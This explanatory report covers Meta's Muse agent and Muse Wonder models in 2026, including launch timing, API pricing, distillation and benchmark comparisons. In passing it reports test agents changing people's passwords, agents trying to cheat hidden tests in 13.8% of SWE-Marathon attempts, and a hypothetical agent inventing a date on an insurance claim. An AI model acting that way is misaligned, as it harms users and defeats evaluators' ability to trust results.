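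This safety work may be why Hatch missed its July launch, but neither Sheasha nor Shopifreaks connects the two. Employees outside the AI lab began testing Hatch that month, and finding that it changed people's passwords would be a good reason to wait. Sheasha also says that most of the effort on the project went into making the agent operate more safely. The public summary of The Information's article says that Meta first needs to make its agents safe, but doesn't mention a date or a delay. Shopifreaks doesn't say when the incidents happened. If most of them happened in the spring, Meta may have fixed the worst problems well before July and missed the date for some other reason.

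### What Connect added

Meta held Connect, its annual developer conference, on September 23, 15 days after the agent's release. Zuckerberg called the agent "the centerpiece of our vision", according to Newton (2026) in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*. He said users would soon be able to talk to it by voice, and that Meta would build it into the operating system of its virtual reality products.

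Meta also announced the Muse Charm, a small device with a screen that shows the user's agent as an animated character. Newton compares it to a smartwatch without a strap. Meta planned to ship it later in the year and had not announced a price. The Charm may be the AI pendant from the leaked plans, brought forward by many months, or it may be a different device.

Zuckerberg told the audience that "millions" had tried the agent. A day earlier, The Information had reported more than 500,000 users in the first week. Both figures can be right, since the agent had been out for two weeks by then and people who tried it once may not count as users. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was unimpressed and noted that Meta's social network Threads had reached 100 million users in five days. The comparison is a little unfair, since only American adults could use the agent and it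 works best for people who give it access to their inbox. But Newton's doubt about the hardware is reasonable, because Meta was preparing a dedicated device before it could know whether people would still be using the agent in a few months.

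## Watermelon's release as Muse Wonder in October 2026

Meta released Watermelon on Monday, October 12, 2026, as two models called Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) identifies them as the models "previously known by the code-name Watermelon". A machine-written Chinese brief also linked the code name to Muse Wonder, but Fried's article is much better evidence because Fried interviewed Alexandr Wang for it. Meta did not use the code name in its newsroom announcement.

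Identifying Muse Wonder as Watermelon also fits what Wang told staff in July, when he called Watermelon the next model after Avocado. Meta released several updates of Avocado and a small model called Muse Glimmer in the meantime, but Muse Wonder is the first model it has described as larger than Muse Spark.

### The October target and the meaning of "launched"

Meta released Muse Wonder seven weeks after The Information reported the October target and 102 days after the July town hall. The company met the target with 19 days to spare.

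As of October 12, Meta had announced Muse Wonder and begun selling it to developers, but had not put it into products that ordinary people use. Months can pass between these steps, so whether the model had launched depends on which step counts as a launch.

| Sense of "launched" | Muse Wonder | Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 12 | October 12 |
| Sold to developers | October 12, through the Meta Model API and Muse Code | October 12, to Muse Code subscribers only |
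| Present in consumer products | Promised "soon" for the Muse agent, starting with subscribers | No plan in the announcement |

The Information's public summary does not specify which kind of launch Meta meant. Meta was on time if the internal documents referred to a release to developers. If they meant that Watermelon would be running in the Muse agent, the October 12 release does not establish whether Meta was on time, and someone who used the agent to book a table that evening would have noticed no difference.

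Meta's shares rose about 4% that afternoon, before the consumer version was available, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### What Meta disclosed about the training

Meta trained both models at Prometheus, which it calls a gigawatt-scale data center. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta did not disclose what share of Prometheus it used to train Watermelon or for how long, so the site's capacity is of little use in estimating how much energy the training took.

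Meta's spending is no better as a guide. In a Cheeky Pint podcast interview with Meta's leaders, published on launch day, Mark Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025, before seeing the models, he was preparing to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang if he was sure it would work. That money was for infrastructure in general, and Watermelon's training would account for only part of it.

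Meta attributes the improvement over Muse Spark to work on two stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more likely. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions.

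In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One of Meta's examples of a job for Muse Wonder is an insurance claim. Pretraining could teach a model what policies and claim letters usually contain, while reinforcement learning could have it file hundreds of claims on a simulated insurer's website, with a reward whenever a claim goes through with the right documents attached.

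Meta also said that Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full have larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. Meta argues that with a stronger base model, what a model learns in later training carries over better to unfamiliar tasks. This matters for an agent because Meta can't simulate every insurer's website in advance.

Meta did not disclose Muse Wonder's parameter count, its training compute, or the amount and sources of its training data. Three days later, Meta published the weights (the parameters themselves) of an older model, which suggest a lower limit on Muse Wonder's size. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the older model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, meaning that the model uses them for any one token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version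 1.2. If version 1.3 is the same size, Muse Wonder probably has more than 816 billion parameters, although "larger" could also refer to the active ones.

The size of Muse Spark also helps to show what Wang's "order of magnitude" might have involved. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose that Avocado also had 42 billion active parameters, which is plausible because Meta's *Models*, a page for developers, describes versions 1.1 and 1.2 as different "checkpoints", or saved states, of Muse Spark. Suppose also that Meta used ten times as much compute for Watermelon and divided the increase equally between a larger model and more training text. Each would then grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2:

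42 billion × 3.2 ≈ 134 billion active parameters

This is only an illustration, because Meta could equally have doubled the model's size and used five times as much text. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have taken a large share of the compute.

Meta's launch announcements did not confirm Wang's claim that the model used ten times Avocado's compute. Euronews' *Meta launches new ‘most capable’ AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called Wonder "our largest and most capable model yet", but that description would also fit a model that used three or thirty times Avocado's compute. The claim still rests on one unnamed person's account of the July town hall.

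### Active Memory and Active Focus

Meta promoted the models with two new terms. One of them, Active Memory, is the ability to carry important information about a user between conversations and retrieve the details relevant to the current task. Wang told Axios that it means "nobody is re-explaining themselves every time".

Suppose a user asks the agent in March to compare home insurance policies, then buys one. In June the user gets help with a complaint about a new sofa and uploads the receipt. In November the user writes only that water has come through the ceiling and ruined the sofa. With Active Memory, the model should retrieve the policy, identify its 14-day deadline for reporting damage, and find the receipt as proof of the price. A system could store all of this and still fail, because the user hasn't mentioned the policy or the receipt and the model has to infer that both are now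 relevant.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so to remember something from March, it needs software that saves the information and puts it back into the model's input. That input can hold about a million tokens, a limit called the context window, in both Wonder models, according to *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). Muse Spark already had a window of that size, so any advance must lie in choosing what to save and when to bring it back. Meta's newsroom announcement does not explain how the model and the surrounding software divide this work. Developers who build agents on Muse Wonder may have to supply the storage.

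Active Focus is the ability to keep working toward a goal when a task becomes difficult. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* describes it as a matter of trying other approaches, recovering from errors, following through, asking for clarification when needed, and checking with the user before doing anything important.

In the sofa case, the insurer's website might reject the photographs because the files are too large. The model shrinks them and tries again. The upload page then stops working, so the model searches the policy for another way to submit a claim and finds an email address. When the insurer offers $400 for a sofa that cost $900, the model should ask the user before accepting.

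The two halves of this definition can conflict. If the form requires the date of the leak and the user never gave one, a model that prioritises finishing over everything else could get past the obstacle by entering a guess, which would put a false statement on an insurance claim. Whether Active Focus is helpful or dangerous therefore depends a good deal on how well the model recognises when to stop and ask.

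The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026), a guide for beginners, includes a small test of the model. Its testers asked Muse Wonder to plan a workshop, changed the number of people attending, and then added a scheduling conflict that made the original plan impossible. To pass, the model had to explain the conflict and ask what could change, and it did. The test took place in one conversation and used no tools, so it could not show whether the model remembers anything months later or copes with a broken website.

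### Access and prices

From the first day, developers could use Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API, paying by the token, or in Muse Code, which runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. The model accepts text, images, video and audio but answers only in text. It runs only on Meta's servers, and ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed no other provider on October 13.

Muse Wonder Full was available only in Muse Code, to people on the $50-a-month Power plan or the $200-a-month Maximum plan. Both prices come from Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a MarkTechPost article. Meta had considered charging $200 for Hatch, and that became the top price of its coding tool, whose customers are more used to paying that much.

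Because Meta keeps Muse Wonder Full out of the API, other companies can't build products on its strongest model, and outside testers have to run the model through Muse Code. A good or bad test result may therefore be partly due to the coding agent.

Muse Wonder's API price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. This was similar to the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), a set of AI-written summaries of a TechCrunch article. Muse Wonder cost far more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, based on the Muse Spark prices in LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a page on software for connecting to models.

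Meta charges a third price, 20 cents per million tokens, for "cached" input, which is text it has already processed in an earlier call and stored. 钛媒体's *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* reported that the model cost as little as 20 cents per million tokens, which is true only of cached input. The cached price matters more for agents than the other two prices because agent software sends the whole history of the task back to the model at every step.

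Suppose that the agent handling the sofa claim needs 100 steps:

- It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and policy documents.
- At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning.
- Each step also brings in 2,000 tokens from outside, such as the text of a web page.

The history then grows by 3,000 tokens a step. Over the whole task the model receives:

100 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 16,850,000 input tokens

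Only 317,000 of these are new when the model receives them, namely the first 20,000 and 3,000 at each of the following 99 steps. The other 16,533,000 are repeats. If Meta's cache catches every repeat, the bill for Muse Wonder is:

0.317 × $4 + 16.533 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $20 ≈ $6.57

| | Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.25 | $4.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.15 | $0.20 |
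| Output, per million tokens | $4.25 | $20.00 |
| The 100-step task, with caching | $3.30 | $6.57 |
| The same task without caching | $21.49 | $69.40 |

Muse Wonder's output price is nearly five times that of Muse Spark 1.3, but using it for this task costs only about twice as much because the two models' cached prices are close. The real bill would fall between the last two rows. Caches usually expire, and an insurance claim involves days of waiting, after which the agent's whole history might be billed at full price again. A stronger model might also need fewer steps.

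Muse Spark also had a much cheaper option for developers who let Meta train future models on their data. They paid 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, which would bring the cost of the sofa claim down to about 8 cents. ModelIndex.ai listed no such discount for Muse Wonder the day after its release.

These figures may explain why Meta planned to give Muse Wonder to the agent's subscribers first. At API prices, the $20 monthly subscription would cover only three tasks of this length. Meta presumably spends less than it charges developers, but a free version for millions of people would still be expensive. The price seems not to have changed by November 10, when LLM Reference's *Meta Model API Models* listed $4 as the highest input price on the service.

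### Whether Meta would release the weights

Meta had released Llama's weights but withheld Muse Spark's in April. In August, Zuckerberg promoted open models again in an essay. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes the essay as appearing together with a new model for developers. At the Wonder launch, Fried reported that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of any model in the family. Wang answered, "We're still committed to open source," and pointed to Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running agents on a user's own machine, but he did not commit to releasing Wonder's weights.

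On October 15 Meta released Muse Spark Open, the older model mentioned above. Meta claims it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence limits commercial use but lets many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls it the strongest American open model by a wide margin and estimates that the week's releases roughly halved the lag of American open models behind Chinese ones. By that account Meta acted on its commitment to open models, even though it did not release its best model openly.

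Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that the EU's AI Act favours such a split because it has an exemption for open-source models. Meta also has a simpler commercial motive, since it can't charge $4 per million tokens for long if competitors can run the same model on their own servers.

Wang clarified his position within days of the launch, saying that Meta would not open its strongest model but would keep releasing good open ones, according to the headline of IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), a Chinese report of October 16. This rules out open weights for Muse Wonder Full while it remains Meta's best model, but leaves room for a release once Meta has something better. Meta had opened Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after its first release, when both version 1.3 and Wonder had overtaken it. Zuckerberg said at the Wonder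 launch that Meta was already working on a higher class of model, so Wonder could be opened in the same way. It had not been by November 10, when LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* listed Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open-weight models and Muse Wonder as available through Meta's API.

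## Which models powered the Muse agent

The Muse agent came out 34 days before Muse Wonder, so it did not need Watermelon to launch. Meta's announcement lists Muse Spark as the agent's first model. Schenck (2026) reported the same on launch day in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, without a version number. Axios wrote only that the agent used "the latest generation of models" from Alexandr Wang's team.

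### The version of Muse Spark at launch

Muse Spark 1.3 is the obvious candidate because Meta released it six days before the agent and its abilities suit the job. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the model can handle several jobs in "a single, long thread" and match each new message to the right one. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a table for Friday, interrupt with a question about a parcel, and then write "make it five people". The model would have to connect that last message to the booking. Meta also trained version 1.3 to ask for help when stuck and to confirm before taking consequential actions.

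Wang had also linked the update to personal agents. According to Axios, developers paid the same for it as for version 1.2, so price was probably not a reason to keep the older version.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that the agent ran on version 1.3 at launch. Employees had been testing the agent for months, so they must have used earlier models or unfinished versions of 1.3. A new model can behave differently in small ways, such as asking less reliably before it pays a deposit, and a careful company might not want to switch models a week before a public launch. Version 1.3 still seems more likely than 1.2, since Meta could have tested it inside the agent well before September 2.

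Claude, which Meta used during development, is less likely to have powered the Muse agent. CallSphere's *Meta Muse Spark*, a software vendor's blog post based on The Information's reporting, describes Hatch as "shipping on Anthropic's models" until Muse Spark could take over. But Hatch had not shipped when The Information described this arrangement in May.

Meta was still paying other companies for AI in the third quarter. On the October 21 earnings call, its finance chief, Susan Li, listed the cost of outside AI tokens among the reasons for higher expenses, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged, partly machine-made Chinese translation of the call. Those payments may well have been for employees' coding tools, so they are weak evidence that the public agent ran on Claude.

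### Meta's October plan for the agent

When Meta released Muse Wonder, it described three uses for the model in the agent:

- Muse Wonder would "soon power experiences" in the agent, beginning with subscribers.
- It would generate artifacts and handle processes that need more intelligence.
- Meta would later use it to develop specialized models for everyone who uses the agent.

In AI products, "artifacts" are usually finished items such as documents, web pages or small apps. Under the plan, Muse Wonder would not necessarily replace Muse Spark throughout the agent. Meta could keep a cheaper model for tasks such as checking a calendar and use Muse Wonder for tasks such as making a wedding seating chart, a demonstration in its launch post. People on the free version would benefit mainly through the specialized models.

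The cost of computing explains much of this caution. Mark Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that the agent used a great deal of computing power, and that Meta expected to use that power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that he also expected the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. That would take time, however, and most users would pay nothing. Meta plans to earn money from them through commissions merchants pay on purchases.

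### How a strong model can help to build cheaper ones

Zuckerberg also told analysts that Meta would distil its most advanced abilities into smaller models for personal agents. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one.

Suppose the restaurant is full on Friday and the agent has three possible next actions. The large model gives each a probability, and the small model's probabilities are still some way off:

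| Next action | Large model | Small model before training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 70% | 40% |
| Try another restaurant | 25% | 30% |
| Book Saturday instead | 5% | 30% |

The training software measures the mismatch with a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (large model's probability × ln of small model's probability)

The loss here is 1.00. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the small model's probabilities matched the large model's exactly, so the software adjusts the small model's parameters to reduce it. A single recorded answer, "ask the user", would give the small model less information, because it would not show that trying another restaurant is reasonable and that booking Saturday without asking is almost always wrong. In practice, models assign these probabilities to tokens rather than whole actions, but the principle is the same.

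Developers can also have the large model attempt thousands of bookings on simulated websites, then train the small model on records of only the successful attempts. Or they can use the large model to grade the small model's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

A small model can't absorb everything through distillation because it has fewer parameters to store knowledge in. It loses least on narrow, repetitive tasks, such as filling in booking forms. A personal agent does many of these tasks, so distilled models suit it well.

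### Whether Muse Wonder reached the agent

Muse Wonder was probably running in the agent for at least some people by October 21, nine days after its release. On the earnings call that day, Zuckerberg said the model had further improved the agent's answer quality, usage and retention. The Chinese translation describes these improvements as already made. To measure them, Meta must have let some people use the agent with Muse Wonder.

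But Zuckerberg's remark does not show how far the rollout had gone. He gave no figures for the improvement and did not say who had the model or since when. Those people could have been subscribers, a test group or Meta's own employees. Nine days is also a very short time to measure whether people keep using a product, unless Meta had begun a trial before the release. Zuckerberg did say that heavy users would pay for access to the top models, which fits the plan to start with subscribers.

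Muse Wonder can't have caused much of the agent's early growth. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by the time of the call, according to the Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The agent had then been out for 43 days (the report wrongly dates its launch to August), and Muse Wonder had been available for only the last nine. Meta also planned to give Muse Wonder to subscribers first, and most people used the free version.

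What happened after October 21 is less clear. Neither the launch post nor Zuckerberg's remarks include a date by which every subscriber would have Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg did not say in those remarks whether it had begun to generate artifacts. A subscriber who asked the agent for a seating chart in early December may have received one made by Muse Wonder without any indication that it was.

### Muse Ember

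On November 9 Meta released Muse Ember, the smallest model in its Muse family. Zuckerberg had told analysts 19 days earlier that a lighter model was coming soon and would reach Muse Wonder's level of intelligence more efficiently. If he meant Muse Ember, he was too optimistic. Muse Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index and Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

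Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* that Muse Ember is the first model Meta trained using Muse Wonder. TrustList's software directory listing, *Muse Ember* (2026), specifies Muse Wonder Full. Meta did not say which part of the training it had automated with Muse Wonder, but Deutscher suggests it may have been post-training.

Without that detail, it is unclear what "trained using" means. Muse Ember may have learned from Muse Wonder's answers, which would make it a distilled version of Watermelon with some of the same skills. Muse Wonder would have had much less influence on Muse Ember if it only wrote code for the training run or managed it.

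The evidence on whether Muse Ember serves the Muse agent is indirect. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Muse Ember as a model for "the work agents repeat all day", such as calling tools, extracting information and reading long documents. Deutscher explains that a large model usually splits a request into smaller tasks and hands them to subagents running on a cheaper model. In Meta's announcement, Saoud Rizwan, the founder of the coding-tool company Cline, recommends Muse Ember for such subagents, which the Muse agent also uses.

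The savings could be large. At list prices, the 100-step insurance claim described earlier would cost about 29 cents with Muse Ember, including a surcharge that TrustList lists for long prompts, against $3.30 with Muse Spark 1.3 and $6.57 with Muse Wonder. If Muse Wonder did a tenth of the work and Muse Ember the rest, the bill would be roughly:

0.1 × $6.57 + 0.9 × $0.29 ≈ $0.92

This leaves out the cost of passing information between the models, but even at double the price the pair would be cheaper than Muse Spark 1.3 alone.

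Meta might not need Muse Wonder for the free version. TrustList reports that Meta's page lists a score of 37 for Muse Spark 1.3 on the Intelligence Index, only one point more than Muse Ember. The 62 points that Muse Spark 1.3 received in September must come from an earlier version of the index. Muse Ember has less factual knowledge than similar models. In a test by Artificial Analysis, it answered 21.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 64%. This would be a drawback in a chatbot but matters less in an agent that can look up facts such as a restaurant's opening hours.

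Artificial Analysis lists Muse Ember as available in Meta's API and Muse Code, and TrustList adds Google's and Oracle's cloud services, but neither mentions the Muse agent. This is only weak evidence against the agent having used Muse Ember, because such lists are meant to show developers where they can use a model. Meta likewise released Muse Spark 1.3 to Muse Code and the API, days before launching an agent that ran on some version of Muse Spark. Meta may therefore have used Muse Ember in the agent by early December, but these sources do not confirm that or identify Muse Ember as one of the specialized models Meta promised in October.

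### One plan or two projects

Meta may have planned Hatch and Watermelon as two steps of one project, first the agent and then a better model for it. Or they may have been separate projects that appeared in the same leaked plans and later received the same brand.

Meta's statements since October suggest that the agent and Muse Wonder were part of a single plan. On the day it released Muse Wonder, the company promised to put the model into the agent, and the launch post describes memory and persistence as abilities that personal agents need. Keverenge accordingly described Muse Wonder as Meta's attempt to keep the agent competitive with those of OpenAI and Google. In a statement quoted by Veiga, Zuckerberg named the agent and Muse Wonder together as milestones "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". But Meta made all these statements when both products already existed,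 and any company would by then present them as parts of a whole.

The earlier evidence suggests that the agent and the model were separate projects. In May, Meta was developing Hatch on Claude and planned to launch it on Muse Spark, so the agent had to work with whichever model was available. The agent's schedule also changed independently of the model's. Meta once intended to release the agent in July, ten to fifteen weeks before Muse Wonder, but the agent was late, which is partly why the gap was only five weeks.

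The projects also seem to have begun at different times. Zuckerberg told analysts that the agent took about eight months to go from a whiteboard idea to a finished product. Counting back from September puts the idea in January 2026, about when OpenClaw was becoming popular. Meta had begun developing Avocado in the summer of 2025, and by April 2026 it was describing a series of ever larger models. Watermelon was next in that series and would probably have existed without Hatch.

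Meta also has other uses for Muse Wonder. On the call, Zuckerberg described training as a large fixed cost and said Meta would sell the model through Muse Code, its API and other services for businesses. Meta was already testing whether the model could improve its advertising and recommendation systems.

The shared name adds little to either case, because Meta uses it so broadly that it reflects marketing more than how the company organised the work. Real Python's beginners' guide *What Is Meta Muse?* counts four related things that Meta calls Muse, including the Muse Charm and a do-it-yourself kit called Muse Gadgets.

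Hatch and Watermelon probably began as separate projects and became parts of one product plan by October. The goal of personal superintelligence, which Zuckerberg set out in July 2025, predates Hatch and may have shaped both projects from the start. An internal document from before September that assigned Watermelon to Hatch would be good evidence that the two were planned together, but none of the reported leaks describes one.

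## Meta's own tests of Muse Wonder

Meta published its test results for the Wonder models on release day, in its launch post and a 13-page model card (a developer's document on a model's results, limits and safety assessment). The results put the models level with the best competitors but not clearly ahead of them. PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a Korean summary that compares the post with the card, counts 14 rows in Meta's table. Nine cover personal and workplace agents, four cover coding, and one is the composite Intelligence Index. The competitors are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A Wonder model comes first in seven rows and Opus 5.5 in six.

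Most of those first places belong to Muse Wonder Full. It beats Opus 5.5 on eight rows and loses on six, while Muse Wonder wins five and loses nine, according to *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. The difference matters for the Muse agent because Meta promised to put Muse Wonder into it, not Muse Wonder Full. PyTorchKR points out that setting Muse Wonder to its highest reasoning effort in the API does not turn it into Muse Wonder Full.

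### Memory, persistence and legal work

MemoryBench, Meta's internal test of long-term memory, gave the Wonder models one of their clearest leads:

| Model | MemoryBench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 85.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.0 |

The two Wonder models are practically tied, so the agent's users should get the full benefit of whatever MemoryBench measures. But Meta designed the test, ran it and published the result, and The Stochastic Parrot notes that the model card does not give the number of questions. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 might be luck. If each question is simply right or wrong, the usual measure of the uncertainty in a score is its standard error:

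standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 3.7 points, so a lead of 4.1 points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the lead would almost certainly be real.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. The Stochastic Parrot gave Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models a 24-question recall test, and all four answered every question correctly. The site could not test Muse Wonder because it only uses services that don't store its data. Simple recall evidently no longer separates the best models. A harder question would be more like the ruined sofa example described earlier, where the model has to identify a receipt from June as relevant in November without being told.

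Meta uses FocusBench to test Active Focus, the ability to keep working toward a goal. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of persistence in changing environments. A high score would be reassuring only if the test also penalised a model for inventing facts to get past an obstacle.

Meta tested legal work with the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Meta says models must work from source documents and follow detailed instructions to produce a piece of legal work. For example, a task might supply a lease and some letters from a landlord and ask for a reply that cites the right clauses. This is closer to what a personal agent does than a multiple-choice law exam is, because the model has to find the relevant facts before applying the law. Meta's other professional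 tests include researching financial information and answering health questions.

### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon tests whether a coding agent can finish a large software project alone. Abundant AI, the company that runs it, developed it with researchers from several universities. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SWE-Marathon* that each of the 20 tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The agent gets two to ten hours.

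One of the tasks is to build a spreadsheet program like Excel:

1. The agent receives a description of the finished program, without instructions on how to write it, and a closed-off computing environment to work in.
2. It writes the program, testing its own work as it goes.
3. Hidden tests then check the result. The spreadsheet has to pass 18 of them, and its calculations must be correct to within a millionth.
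4. Another AI agent opens the spreadsheet and uses it as a person would, to judge the interface.
5. The lower of the two results counts, so a spreadsheet that calculates perfectly still fails if its buttons don't work.

Attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average. The agent tried to cheat in 13.8% of them, for example by looking for ways around the tests. This is partly why the final tests are hidden.

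When Desai and colleagues published their results in June 2026, no system, including GPT-5.5, had solved 30% of the tasks. Alexandr Wang told staff in July that Watermelon had matched GPT-5.5. In October, Meta reported 57.5% for Muse Wonder Full, compared with 46.3% for a competing model. Unless the tasks became much easier in between, the finished Watermelon was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at long software projects. This makes Wang's claim about the unfinished version easier to believe, but doesn't confirm it.

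The lead over current competitors is less certain. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, Muse Wonder Full scored 53.1%, according to PyTorchKR, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 51.3%. Meta's table does not include Sonnet 5.5. Adding it and using Muse Wonder's official score reduces the lead from 11 points to 1.8.

Chance could account for a difference of that size. In June, Desai and colleagues ran every task five times, 100 attempts per system, which can produce only whole percentages. The October scores must come from a different number of attempts. All four correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 160, which suggests eight attempts at each task:

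| Result | Score | Successes, if there were 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full, Meta's table | 57.5% | 92 |
| Muse Wonder Full, official leaderboard | 53.1% | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, official leaderboard | 51.3% | 82 |
| Competing model, Meta's table | 46.3% | 74 |

If so, the difference between any two of these scores has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Muse Wonder Full's lead over Sonnet 5.5 is three successful attempts, well within that error. The seven-attempt gap between Meta's figure and the official one could also be luck. The 11-point lead in Meta's table is probably real, because it is about twice the standard error.

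Even this calculation treats the 160 attempts as independent, but an agent that can't build a spreadsheet will probably fail at it all eight times. With only 20 different projects, the scores are a rougher guide to how the models would do on a new one than the calculation suggests.

### How the test setup can move a score

Meta did not test all the models under the same conditions. An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its input and handles errors. On SWE-Marathon, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to the model card as reported in 雷峰网's *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Muse Wonder Full ran at the "xhigh" reasoning level. Meta describes its runs of competitors' models as "best-effort", meaning it tried to run them well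 but may not have found their best settings.

A simple calculation shows how much a harness can matter. Suppose a software project has five stages, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ruins the project, the chance of success is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Now suppose a better harness notices when a stage has failed, restores the last working version and lets the model try again once. The chance of getting through each stage rises to 99%, because the model has to fail twice in a row:

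0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

The same model's score has risen from 59% to 95%. Real improvements are usually smaller, since a harness misses some errors and a model often repeats its mistake. But the example shows why an 11-point difference between two models in different harnesses may come from the harnesses.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle information. In an example from 雷峰网, a test run produces thousands of lines of output. One harness passes all of it to the model, which gradually loses track of the original request, while another picks out the important errors. The amount of text a model can take in sometimes depends on the product too. In the June study by Desai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and one million through the API.

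It still makes sense to test each model in its maker's own harness, since that is how most customers will use it. Such a test compares products, which helps someone choosing a coding tool but is less useful to someone who wants to know how Muse Wonder would do inside the Muse agent. To address this, Desai and colleagues tested several models in both their makers' products and a shared open-source harness.

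Critics had raised the problem with earlier Muse models. After the release of Muse Spark 1.1, the software engineer Addy Osmani asked Meta to publish its exact harness and resource limits alongside its scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, wrote that the published numbers alone might suggest that Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, but that "the reality is more complicated". Meta answered part of this criticism in October by naming the harnesses its competitors used, though the comparison remained uneven.

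Some differences in setup are unimportant. In its April notes on testing the first Muse Spark, Meta disclosed that it had averaged 15 attempts per problem on a coding benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified but only 10 for the competing model Grok 4.2. Extra attempts make an average more precise but not higher. Meta also disclosed that it had repaired faulty tests for three of the benchmark's 500 problems, which could change a score by at most 0.6 points.

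### The generalization experiment

A model can score well on benchmarks because its developer trained it on very similar tasks, a practice that critics call "benchmaxxing". Meta included an experiment in the launch post to show that Muse Wonder Full also does well on tasks outside its training.

The researchers sorted tasks into two groups, one representing what Meta had concentrated on in post-training and the other made up of tasks it had not targeted. They then ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At a higher level, the model does more calculation before it answers, which usually improves the result. They plotted each run as a point, with its score on the targeted tasks on the horizontal axis and its average score on the untargeted tasks on the vertical axis.

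The following scores are invented, but they show the pattern that Meta reported:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Targeted tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Low | 50 | 40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Medium | 60 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | High | 70 | 52 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Low | 70 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | High | 80 | 64 |

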